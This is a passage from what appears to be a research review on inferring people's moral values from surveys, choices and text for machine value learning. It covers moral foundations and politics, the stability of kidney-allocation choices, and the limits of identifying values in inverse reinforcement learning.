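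Two further experiments tested whether the choices depend on deliberate thought. Students counted tones during the task in one experiment and drank alcohol before it in the other. In both, their choices matched the MFQ no less closely than a control group's did, which fits the view that the choices are intuitive. However, each experiment had fewer than 100 people, many students in the first miscounted the tones, and nobody measured blood alcohol levels in the second.

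### Judging particular wrongs

Phrases like "treat everyone equally" are still abstract, and people may agree more about particular cases than about principles. In February 2022, the polling company YouGov showed 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States pairs of concrete wrongs and asked which was worse. For example, one man lies about how many days he has taken off work, and another punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain. Each person judged six pairs drawn from 74 scenarios, each of which violated one foundation. The political scientists who designed the survey used a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how severe each group of respondents found each wrong.

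In April 2023, YouGov ran the same kind of survey with 2,321 Americans, but the pairs came from the MFQ. Respondents chose which of two statements they agreed with more, or which of two considerations mattered more to their moral thinking. The table shows how closely the estimates for the left and the right correlated.

| | Left and right | Strongly left and strongly right |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete wrongs, Britain | .94 | .63 |
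| Concrete wrongs, United States | .91 | .82 |
| MFQ items, United States | .37 | .05 |

The figures for people at the extremes are imprecise, especially the .05, whose 95 per cent interval runs from −.43 to .54, but the contrast between the two kinds of question is large. The political scientists conclude that earlier research overstated the moral differences between liberals and conservatives, because people give answers that make sense of their politics when asked about abstract principles, or imagine different cases from one another.

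Part of the contrast may come from how varied the scenarios were. People easily agree on which wrong is worse when one is trivial and the other appalling, and the concrete wrongs differed much more in severity than the MFQ items did in importance. Suppose left and right each depart from a shared ranking by the same amount in both surveys. If the shared part has a standard deviation four times larger for the concrete wrongs, a correlation of about .38 for the MFQ items would correspond to one of about .91 for the wrongs, even though the two sides disagree just as much in absolute terms.

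This cannot be the whole explanation, because liberals and conservatives also differed less in the weight they gave each foundation, except loyalty, when they judged concrete wrongs. They gave purity violations about the same weight, even though purity is supposed to be one of the foundations that divide them most. An earlier, smaller survey, in which 416 Americans aged 18 to 40 rated similar scenarios one at a time, did find a strong link between purity and politics.

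Scott Clifford and his colleagues deliberately left political content out of the scenarios they wrote. The scenarios are therefore good for measuring moral reactions that political parties have not already shaped, but the results may not apply to issues such as abortion or immigration, about which a learner would often have to make predictions.

Which foundation a wrong violated explained 38 per cent of the variation in severity in Britain and 31 per cent in the United States, and the rest depended on the particular case. A system that represented each person by five weights would therefore miss most of what makes one wrong seem worse than another, and nearly everyone would share much of what it missed. It would probably do better to learn the shared judgments first and then look for how individuals differ from them.

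The weights also don't reliably show which opinions someone holds as a matter of morality. In *Values in Context*, Teas, Hanson and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 3,327 people in total, asking whether liberals and conservatives connect different foundations with moral conviction, the sense that an attitude rests on right and wrong. The political differences they found were inconsistent across four issues and did not always match the theory. They suggest that foundations may predict people's positions better than they predict moral conviction, and that authority may partly reflect convention. If so, a man who always addresses his professor by title may be respecting custom without thinking it would be wrong to do otherwise.

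### Saving electricity, giving and voting

To be useful to a value learner, foundations also have to show up in what people do. Milfont, Davies and Wilson (2019), in *The Moral Foundations of Environmentalism*, asked 144 New Zealand students how often they did 15 things that save electricity, such as turning off lights in empty rooms. They also asked 233 people, recruited mainly through a magazine column, how they felt about the Green Party.

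| Correlation with | Saving electricity | Warmth towards the Green Party |
|---|---|---|
| Individualizing foundations | .41 | .19 |
| Binding foundations | .07 | −.24 |
| Liberal ideology | .08 | .46 |

Individualizing scores accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in saving electricity, and ideology for less than 1 per cent. Ideology mattered much more for feelings about a party. Individualizing scores and electricity saving were both self-reported, so students who like to think of themselves as caring may also have exaggerated how often they turn off lights. A general habit of giving high ratings cannot explain the result, because binding scores were almost unrelated to saving electricity.

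Binding scores, which measure concern for loyalty, authority and purity, had a correlation of −.24 with support for the Green Party, but the association fell to .01 when Milfont and colleagues compared people with the same ideology. Individualizing scores kept a small association of .14. On its own, the binding correlation could be mistaken for evidence that people with strong binding concerns dislike the Greens for moral reasons. A model trained to predict party support from binding scores would make useful predictions, but all of their accuracy would come from the link between those scores and ideology.

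Political orientation also interacted with individualizing scores. More liberal students saved more electricity than less liberal ones if their individualizing scores were high, but saved less if their scores were low. A model that gives each foundation one fixed weight for everybody would miss this, although an interaction found in a sample of 144 could easily fail to replicate.

In *Moral Values and Voting*, Enke (2020) surveyed 4,011 Americans in the autumn of 2017. He scored each person's universalism by adding care and fairness and subtracting loyalty and authority, leaving out purity. People one standard deviation more universalist were 21 percentage points less likely to report having voted for Donald Trump over Hillary Clinton. The score alone explained about 20 per cent of the variation in votes.

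That result could simply mean that universalists are Democrats, so Enke also looked at the Republican primaries, where voters choose among candidates of the same party. His analysis of campaign documents had found that Trump used less universalist language than his main rivals. Enke therefore expected less universalist Republicans to prefer Trump, and they did. A one-standard-deviation increase in universalism went with a 10-point drop in the probability of voting for Trump, or 9.5 points after Enke also accounted for income, education, religiosity, population density and views on policies such as gun control.

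However, the score explained only 3 per cent of the variation in primary votes. Some of the fall from 20 per cent is expected, because people who vote in the same primary probably differ less in their morals than the whole electorate does. But the effect of a given difference in universalism also halved. Most, but not all, of what we can learn about a general-election vote from people's foundations therefore seems to overlap with party.

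Respondents completed the MFQ almost a year after the election, and supporting Trump may have changed their answers. Enke checked this using official county results and 277,060 MFQ responses from YourMorals.org. Counties with less universalist scores gave Trump more votes. This held when he used only the differences between counties that were predictable from scores collected before Trump's political career, so Trump's campaign is unlikely to have created the link. However, county averages do not show how any individual voted, since the less universalist people in a county may not be the ones who voted for Trump.

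Enke also found that more universalist people gave a larger share of a hypothetical $99 to an international charity and less to local firefighters. They also reported donating and volunteering more for distant causes relative to local ones. His universalism score predicted these answers much better than income or education did. But the $99 was hypothetical and the donations were self-reported, whereas a machine might have actual bank records.

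### Moral language

The simplest tools for finding moral foundations in writing count words from a list, as in the study of Reddit posts during the recession. Others turn words or sentences into vectors, which are rows of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and measure how close a text is to typical moral words or to the statements in the MFQ. More recently, researchers have trained language models on examples labelled by people.

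Stecker and Hopp (2025), in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, applied six of these tools to 810 manifestos from 29 countries, using English translations where necessary. Different tools mostly gave almost unrelated scores. The clearest exception was two word lists, one an expanded version of the other. A third word list, built from passages that a large crowd of human coders had highlighted in news texts, agreed with neither. One of the vector methods scored all the foundations so similarly, with correlations of roughly .6 to .9, that its scores barely distinguished care from authority.

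The choice of tool also affected the link with politics. Stecker and Hopp tested whether more traditionalist parties use different moral language, comparing 92 party manifestos with expert ratings of the parties' positions on cultural issues. For fairness and purity, the association with traditionalism was positive with some tools and negative with others. Two teams could therefore study the same parties with the same theory and reach contradictory findings because they used different tools.

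One of the six tools could still be right while the others are wrong. Manifestos are also an unusual kind of text, and tools built for news articles or social media may work better on those. But anyone who uses one of these scores to measure a party's morals needs independent evidence that the tool works on manifestos.

The most sophisticated tool in the comparison was MoralBERT, a set of language models trained on posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook. Human coders had marked which foundations each post expressed, and in its developers' tests MoralBERT reproduced their labels better than GPT-4 did. But the labels describe what a post expresses, which may not match its writer's values. A woman who writes "so much for loyalty" after her bank raises its fees may not care much about loyalty. To learn people's foundations, a model would need training data that pair their writing with good measures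 of their values.

Language also depends on the audience. Enke found that Trump's language became much more universalist around the time his last rival for the Republican nomination dropped out, and that Clinton's became more communal when she won the Democratic nomination. It is hard to believe that both changed their moral outlook within weeks, in opposite directions, just as each began to appeal to the whole country. Other people adjust their words too, when they write to their employer or in a group where everyone shares the same politics.

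With enough text, some of this variation averages out. For politicians with at least 100 documents in each year, the balance of universalist and communal language correlated .88 between the year before an election and the election year. Between the two halves of a single document, the correlation was only .52. A few posts would therefore be weak evidence of how someone usually writes, and even weaker evidence of what they value. Someone's style could also be stable because they keep writing for the same audience.

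### Has the machine found a foundation or a party?

Suppose a machine has a record that Rosa gave $50 to a veterans' charity. She may have given out of loyalty to people who served her country, because she cares about the injured, or because supporting veterans is part of her political party's identity. Or a colleague may have asked her for a donation in front of everyone. The machine can distinguish these explanations only from other choices, in which these motives would lead her to act differently.

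| If Rosa gave because of | Injured civilians abroad | Her struggling old school | Her party's tax campaign | Veterans again, in private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Care | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Party identity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Social pressure | No | No | No | No |

Real people have mixed motives, so the machine would work with probabilities. For example, it might start by treating the four explanations as equally likely, and assume that people moved by loyalty or party identity would make the first gift with a probability of .3, and people moved by care or social pressure with a probability of .2. After the gift, loyalty and party identity would each have a probability of 30 per cent, and the other two 20 per cent. If Rosa then also gives to her old school, which someone moved by loyalty would do with a probability of .3 and anyone else with a probability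 of .05, the probability of loyalty rises to .09/.125, or 72 per cent. If she had instead given to the veterans in private, that would have largely ruled out social pressure, but loyalty and party identity would still be equally likely.

Large datasets do not remove this problem if they consist mostly of choices like the first one. Browsing histories may make it worse, since the news sites people visit can reveal their politics directly. A model trained to predict MFQ loyalty scores from such records could do fairly well by estimating how conservative each person is. Based on Castilla-Estévez's pooled correlations, predictions made only from people's left-right position would correlate about .28 with loyalty and .39 with authority. A model has to exceed those figures before its accuracy is evidence that it has detected a foundation.

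Detailed records could predict people's moral foundations better than a single survey question about politics simply by measuring politics more precisely. People on the same side differ in how strongly they hold their views and which wing of the party they prefer, and the records may capture these differences better than the question does. Tests within one party have the same problem. Republicans who chose Donald Trump over Marco Rubio may have differed in their morals from those who chose Rubio, but the two groups also belonged to different factions.

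A better test would use people whose moral foundations are not the ones their politics would predict. Researchers could recruit liberals with a strong sense of loyalty, such as committed trade unionists, and conservatives who put little weight on it. They would need to measure loyalty through choices with no obvious connection to party politics, such as whether to stand by a friend in trouble at work, because some MFQ items are too close to politics. A predictor that has learned loyalty should give the liberals in this group higher scores than the conservatives, while one that has learned politics will give them lower scores.

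## Trials in which models learned people's moral choices over repeated sessions

A model that has learned someone's moral choices well may still predict that person's choices badly a week later. Few researchers have tested for this, because most studies that collect moral choices to train models question each person only once. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to five sessions, and trained models to predict their choices.

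### The kidney trial

Participants read about two hypothetical patients and chose which of them should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features: dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, daily drinks before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, weekly hours of work possible afterwards, years on the waiting list, and the chance of rejecting the organ. A session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who completed all five typically took a little over eight days.

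Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, so someone who completed all five sessions judged each of them ten times. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions to make the pairs harder to recognize. In one easy pair, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and the other's only advantage was gaining 15 years of life instead of 10. In one hard pair, the first patient had waited longer, could work more, and had a healthier weight and no criminal record. The second had more children, would gain more years of life, did not drink and was slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

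Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five. The results are based on the 404.

### Response stability and model stability

Response stability is the share of times a person gives their more common answer to a repeated pair. Someone who picks patient A in eight of ten showings has a response stability of 80 per cent and an instability of 20 per cent. Average instability ranged from about 6 to 20 per cent depending on the pair, and was higher for the hard pairs.

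On the hardest pairs, people gave their less common answer 20 per cent of the time, which is more than halfway from perfect consistency to tossing a coin. If someone tossed a coin for every answer, one side would usually come up more often by luck, so the less common answer would average about 38 per cent of ten tosses, or 34 per cent of six, rather than 50 per cent.

Model stability concerns the whole pattern of a person's choices. For each session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the person's 60 choices, then had the models from two sessions predict choices for 10,000 new random pairs. They compared how often the two models agreed with how often they would agree by chance:

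model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a woman's Monday and Wednesday models agree on 80 per cent of the new pairs. If each model picks patient A half the time, they would agree on 50 per cent by chance, so her model stability is .30/.50, or .6. A score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

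A person can give consistent answers to repeated pairs without having a stable model, or the reverse. If Omar decides mainly by children on Monday and mainly by years of life on Wednesday, his models will differ, but he will give the same answer on both days to a repeated pair in which one patient is better on both. Ines weighs each feature the same way in both sessions, so her models hardly differ, but she may change her answer to a repeated pair if the two patients' advantages almost cancel out for her.

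The models from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation between agreement and the time gap was only −.12. Some disagreement is inevitable even for someone who never changes, because 60 choices are not many for estimating eight weights. But this estimation error should be about the same after two days as after eight, so the decline in agreement over time is better evidence of real change than the disagreement itself. That change need not be moral, because people also had the most practice between the sessions furthest apart and may have found quicker ways of doing the task.

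### Which choices and people were unstable

For each pair of patients, Keswani and colleagues used a person's other choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. The pair was hard for that person if the two patients came out nearly equal on those weights. People were less consistent on hard pairs, and also if they spread their attention over more features. The researchers estimated that someone who relied equally on four features would be about 8 percentage points less stable than someone who relied equally on two. Slower decisions were also associated with less stability.

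The researchers argue from these links that instability is not just random noise. However, noise would also produce the link with difficulty. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person with fixed weights picks the less favoured option about 38 per cent of the time when the choice is hard (log-odds of 0.5), but only about 5 per cent of the time when it is easy (log-odds of 3). The difficulty measure also partly reflects inconsistency, because the model estimates weights close to zero for someone who answers erratically, and every pair then looks hard.

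The researchers then split the participants at the median on each kind of stability, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with few features and relied more and more on the main one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features and also came to rely more on the main one |
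| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and their importance kept shifting |

The two kinds of stability correlated at .65, so most people were stable on both or unstable on both. In the last group, the total shift in feature importance correlated at .74 with session number. But that total adds up the changes between successive sessions and can never fall, so it would rise even if the changes were only errors in estimating the weights. People in this group also answered faster than those in the third group, which suggests that some of them were not thinking very hard.

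### How well models predicted the choices

Keswani and colleagues trained two small neural networks for each participant on 80 per cent of that person's choices and tested them on the rest. One network scored each patient and compared the scores as in the Bradley-Terry model, while the other predicted the choice directly. They also trained a language model, GPT-2, on half of the choices pooled from all participants.

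The score-based networks' error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both, and the direct networks showed a similar gap. The pooled language model's gap was only about 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups, so the smaller gap does not show that pooling solves the problem of instability. The pooled model probably missed what was distinctive about the stable people, whom the individual networks predicted well. GPT-2, released in 2019, is far weaker than current language models, so a newer model might do better with the same choices.

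Much of the 16-point gap could arise even if people's morals didn't change. If someone randomly gives their less common answer to a pair 20 per cent of the time, even a model that has their exact weights will be wrong about that pair 20 per cent of the time.

A better test for real change is whether a model gets worse as its training data age. The researchers trained a network on each session in turn and tested it on later sessions. For the least stable group, errors increased with the number of choices since training for three of the four training sessions, but the increase was small. For networks trained on the first session, the regression estimates imply that errors rose over four further sessions by about 4 percentage points in the least stable group and about 2 in the most stable. Over this short period, inconsistency hindered prediction much more than drift did.

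### Earlier retests

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), a team overlapping with the previous one, reported similar figures in an earlier kidney study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Participants changed their responses to controversial scenarios about 10 to 18 per cent of the time, and again did so more often when decisions were difficult or responses were slower. Each group had fewer than 50 participants, and their rates of change varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14 to 15 percentage points. Since no rate can be below zero, many people must have been almost perfectly consistent while others changed their answers often. The average rate would therefore be a poor guide to how far a machine should trust any one person's choices.

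In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, mostly in Britain, to judge six dilemmas in which one person must die so that five can live. Participants rated each dilemma twice, 6 to 8 days apart, on a scale from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). Ratings in the two rounds correlated at .66 on average, close to many retest results for the MFQ. About 49 per cent of ratings changed, and 14 per cent reversed, crossing the midpoint and moving 3.6 points on average. Among participants, 54 per cent reversed at least one judgment.

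That 14 per cent is not directly comparable with the kidney figures, because it measures how often two answers differ, while response instability measures how often a person gives their less common answer. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has an instability of 20 per cent, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of their answers differ, or about 36 per cent. A reversal rate of 14 per cent corresponds to an instability of about 8 per cent, or somewhat more if some people are much less stable than others. Answers to the dilemmas were therefore about as stable as answers to the easier kidney pairs, though people could also avoid taking a side by choosing the midpoint, which the kidney study did not allow.

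### Telling change from noise

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran a third round with 241 of the same people to see whether the changes lasted. The odds of reversing a judgment between the second and third rounds were nearly five times higher if the person had reversed it between the first and second. They concluded that the changes did not generally persist.

That conclusion seems too strong. People reversed about 12 per cent of their judgments between the second and third rounds. Given the fivefold difference in odds, this implies that they reversed roughly 30 per cent of the judgments they had already reversed once, and about 9 per cent of the others. If the first reversals had been pure noise, the third answer would have been as likely to match the first as the second, so about half should have reversed again. If they had all been lasting changes, close to 9 per cent should have. The estimate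 of 30 per cent is about midway between the two, which suggests that some of the first reversals were noise and others were changes that lasted at least a week.

Even so, only 16 per cent of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their minds, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

The kidney trial also allows noise to be separated from change, because participants judged the repeated pairs twice in each session. Hardly anyone's values change within 22 minutes, so disagreement between two answers in the same session is mostly noise. If people contradicted themselves on a pair 25 per cent of the time within a session and 35 per cent of the time between sessions, the extra 10 points would reflect something that changed between the sessions. Response stability combines both kinds of disagreement in one number, but Keswani and colleagues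 have published their data, so other researchers could separate them.

Even a perfect separation would not show whether a change was moral. Suppose that in the first session a woman considers patients' children, years of life, drinking and criminal record, but by the fifth session she considers only their children. She may have become tired of the task and started looking for the line she cares about most. Or, after nearly 300 choices, she may have realized that children are what matters to her. She would make the same choices in either case, but a machine should learn from her first session if she was tired and from her last if she was working out what she thinks.

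This is why Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone cannot show which changes a machine should follow. The same problem arises for people who kept using many features and contradicting themselves. They may not have formed a view yet, in which case a machine should ask them more questions. Or they may want to weigh every case afresh, in which case it could learn from their current choices and point out the inconsistencies.

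The shift towards fewer features continued from session to session. Tiredness that builds up during a session should largely disappear over the two days before the next one, so it cannot easily explain the shift, although growing boredom with the whole study could.

Keswani and colleagues asked people who completed all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. The answers matched the models least well in the two groups with stable responses. These people relied on few features but reported that more of them mattered. This could be because they still cared about features they no longer bothered to read, or because people like to think that they considered everything. The difference between the groups was only just significant, and it did not appear when the researchers compared people's rankings of the features or their written descriptions of how they had decided.

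### Conflict that looks like noise

Some inconsistent choices may come from a conflict between a person's priorities rather than from changed views or carelessness. Flanagan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that a person can have several such priorities and no settled way of trading them off. Someone who thinks that children need their parents and that people who have waited longest should go first may be unable to choose between two patients, a mother of three and a childless man who has waited eleven years. If a survey forces her to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow.

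Flanagan and Si show that Bradley-Terry models cannot represent this kind of conflict, because they treat it as random variation around a single score. In simulations, a learner needed considerably fewer questions when people could say they were undecided. Flanagan and Si also describe priorities that concern the whole set of decisions. For example, a participant might want kidneys to go to parents and childless patients in fair proportion, and so choose the childless patient after favouring several parents. Her answers to the repeated pairs would then look inconsistent even though she was following a rule.

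To correct for inconsistent answers, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate how likely each recorded preference is to have flipped and train models to be robust to such flips. The standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that in many domains people have no preference until someone asks for it. This seems too sweeping for the kidney choices, since people answered the easy pairs the same way about 94 per cent of the time, but it may be true of the hardest pairs.

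Researchers can be surer that a change in moral judgments is real if they cause it. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), 124 people answered a set of moral dilemmas alone. A week later, some of them discussed the same dilemmas with a chatbot that had been given a particular moral outlook, and two weeks after that everyone answered alone again. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects on moral judgments that were still present after 14 to 16 days, although only 47 people returned for the follow-up. Random noise should affect randomly assigned groups equally, so a lasting difference between them is evidence of real change. Such experiments do not measure how often people's judgments change when nobody is trying to influence them.

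### What a longer trial would need

The kidney trial lasted days, while a machine that acted on someone's values might rely on them for years. The patients were hypothetical, and the participants were members of the public with no experience of allocating organs. The two-thirds who dropped out before a third session may also have been less careful or less consistent than those who stayed, in which case the true instability is higher than the trial measured.

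The trial also did not measure moral foundations, so it cannot show which of them, if any, influenced the weight someone gave to criminal records. Keswani and colleagues asked about politics only once, at the end of the fifth session, and did not report whether political views were related to stability.

A study that filled these gaps would follow the same people for several years, including at least one election. Every six months, they would complete the MFQ-2, answer enough political questions to make the two measures about equally reliable, and make moral choices in two or three sessions over a fortnight. Some choices would appear twice in a session. Differences between a person's answers within a session would measure noise, differences between sessions in the same fortnight would capture moods and tiredness, and any further differences from one half-year to the next would suggest slower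 change.

The choices should cover more than kidneys, including partisan issues and matters with no obvious link to politics. Some should have real consequences, such as deciding which of two charities receives the researchers' money. People should be able to say they cannot decide, and to explain any answer that contradicts an earlier one. In *From Recommendation to Reflection*, Samkari and Eskridge (2026) propose a system that would examine contradictions in a similar way during a simulated wildfire. It would present decisions again in morally stronger terms to see whether a contradiction reflects the situation or a change of values. They have not yet reported results.

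If researchers repeatedly measured people's politics, moral choices and foundation scores, they could test whether someone's politics shift before or after their choices do, and whether foundation scores help predict the new choices once politics is accounted for. They could also train a model on the first year's choices and test how much better or worse it predicts the fourth year's choices than a model given only the person's politics.

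Keeping people in the study would be the hardest part. If participants dropped out as quickly as they did between the first and fifth kidney sessions, researchers would need about 9,300 attentive people at the start to finish with 1,000. They would have to pay people well to return, and try to find out why others left.

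## What choices can reveal in principle when values and politics move together

Even if researchers recorded every choice a thousand people made over decades, they could not determine what those people value from those choices alone, because different values can lead to exactly the same choices. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible explanation. Values are only partly identifiable from behaviour, even when they never change.

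### Many reward functions for the same conduct

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy. Even if we know that someone always acts in the best way for their goals, a large set of reward functions fits their behaviour. Mario Martin's lecture slides give the extreme case, in which every state of the world earns the same reward and any behaviour is therefore optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This selects one reward function, but the behaviour doesn't show that it is the right one.

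The problem remains after we discard the silly candidates. Suppose a veteran joins his regiment's association and a year later visits an injured comrade through it. His discount factor is 0.9, meaning he values a reward a year away at 0.9 of its full value. The table shows two reward functions that could explain what he does. Not joining is worth 0 in both.

| | Joining | Visiting a year later | Leaving a year later without a visit | Total if he joins and visits | Total if he joins and leaves |
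|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved by care | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0 | −1.0 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 1.7 | −1.0 |
| Moved by loyalty | 0.8 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.7 | −1.0 |

In the first row, membership is a chore he accepts for the sake of the visit. In the second, he likes belonging and would hate to leave. Every course of action has the same total in both rows, so he would behave identically. The second row comes from the first by a change known as potential shaping, which gives each state a potential and adds this to the reward for each step:

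discount factor × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

Here membership has a potential of 2 and everything else has 0, so joining gains 1.8 and the step out of membership loses 2.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much various kinds of data leave unknown. If a person chooses better options more often but not always, as in the Bradley-Terry model, then even unlimited observation of their behaviour cannot determine potential shaping or how the reward for an action divides among its possible outcomes. For example, a woman gives to a veterans' charity that spends half its gifts on hospital care and half on parades, and she cannot tell which hers will fund. Her gift might be worth 4 to her if it pays for care and 0 if it pays for a parade, or the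 other way round. Either way it is worth 2 on average, so she gives equally often.

This matters only when circumstances change, because until then all the remaining reward functions recommend the same actions. If the charity starts to spend everything on parades, the woman's gift is worth either 0 or 4, depending on the reward function. If illness makes the veteran discount next year at 0.3, joining and visiting is worth −0.1 under the first reward function, so he should stay away, and 1.1 under the second, so he should join. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward function learned in one environment may be wrong almost without limit in another where actions have different consequences. In politics, the consequences of actions change all the time. For example, a vote for the same party can bring a different policy after each change of leader.

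Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that when people act somewhat randomly, observing them in more than one environment narrows the set of reward functions that could explain their choices. Suppose the woman can also give to a charity that spends 80 per cent on care. That gift is worth 3.2 to her if she values the care and 0.8 if she values the parades, so how readily she gives would reveal which she values.

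Asking people to compare options also reveals more than watching them, if the questions are specific enough. The veteran's two reward functions give the same totals for whole courses of action, so comparing those cannot tell the functions apart. Asking about joining alone, apart from anything that follows, can, because joining is worth −1.0 in one and 0.8 in the other. According to Skalse and colleagues, unlimited comparisons of such fragments would determine the reward for everything that can actually happen. They also found that inconsistent answers carry more information than consistent ones. If someone always prefers famine relief to the regimental fund, we learn only that she ranks it higher, but if she prefers it 62 per cent of the time, we also learn that she values it only slightly more. We can infer this only if we know how her inconsistency depends on the difference in value. The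 veteran may also be unable to say what joining is worth apart from what it leads to.

### Separating values from errors

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how people turn their goals into actions, but in practice it has to work that out too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The paper shows that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The table applies this argument to a man who gives to his regimental fund every year.

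| What he wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|
| To help his old comrades | Fairly sensibly, with lapses |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores what he wants |
| To do exactly what he does | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what he does | As badly as possible |
| To hurt his old comrades | The reverse of sensibly, with lapses |

All five rows predict the same gifts, and they would predict the same behaviour in every other situation, so watching him in more environments does not help, though it helped with the woman and the charities. The choice among the rows matters a great deal to a machine acting for him. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem to show that, if every reward function remains possible, any policy the machine follows could fall short by at least half as much as the worst possible policy would.

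Choosing the simplest explanation can't tell us whether the man wants to help his comrades or hurt them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation has to be able to produce the man's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than one for the behaviour itself. The second, third and fourth rows need only a few lines more than that, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The fifth row is the first with two signs reversed, which adds almost nothing to the program's length.

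A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to say how people err. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted would have to specify the size of the effect for each. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer but don't prove it, partly because nobody has defined a "reasonable" explanation precisely enough to prove anything about its length. Their other results also assume a programming language without a built-in shortcut for the realistic explanation.

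The argument is sound for a learner that assumes nothing about people except that simpler explanations are more likely. But people regularly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions would let a machine learn the rest from data. Assuming that people usually succeed at easy tasks would rule out the last two rows. Assuming that people want a few kinds of outcome, and want them in many different situations, would rule out the second and third rows. Moral foundations theory could supply an assumption of this second type.

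Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls her opponent Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. The call is consistent with both explanations, but we could tell which is right if we knew her reasoning. We could also tell from a hand in which she knew his cards, assuming she acts sensibly on what she knows.

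A similar question comes up whenever someone votes against their apparent values. Suppose a man who seems to care about veterans votes for a candidate who plans to cut their benefits. He may care less than he seems to, or he may have heard from partisan news that the candidate will raise them. Asking him what he thinks the candidate will do would help to distinguish these explanations. If he knew about the cuts and voted out of solidarity with his party, it is harder to settle whether he made a mistake, because observers will disagree about whether that solidarity is bias or loyalty.

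His own opinion is useful but may change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument. A machine that asks the man whether his vote was a mistake may therefore get a different answer after the next campaign.

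### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether it is enough for a designer's assumptions to be roughly right. They measured success by whether the learned reward function ranks all courses of action in the same order as the true one.

Models that assume perfectly optimal behaviour failed this test even when that assumption was true, except in trivial environments, because optimal behaviour shows what someone likes best but little about how they rank the other options. Models that allow for noisy choices passed when their assumptions were true. The only error they could contain and still pass was a wrong guess about how noisy the person's choices are, because that multiplies the reward function by a constant and doesn't change the ranking.

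The harmless error still matters for tracking someone over time. Suppose a woman's estimated weights double from one year to the next, from 1.0 to 2.0 on care and from 0.5 to 1.0 on loyalty. Both values may matter twice as much to her, or she may just be choosing more carefully. We cannot tell which from her choices, but we can tell that she gives loyalty half the weight of care in both years, so a machine should track that ratio.

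Skalse and Abate also allowed for approximately correct answers, measuring the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, or is wrong about what actions lead to, the learned reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one, however small the mistake. Many such learners assume that people discount the future by the same proportion each year, but experiments suggest that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

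These are worst cases, so they don't show how large the error usually is. The proof of a related result, about small errors in the observed behaviour itself, relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything at stake, and Skalse and Abate think such people are unlikely. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors that shrank as the models improved. Better psychological models of behaviour should therefore help in practice, though no theorem guarantees how much.

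### Three explanations for one change in giving

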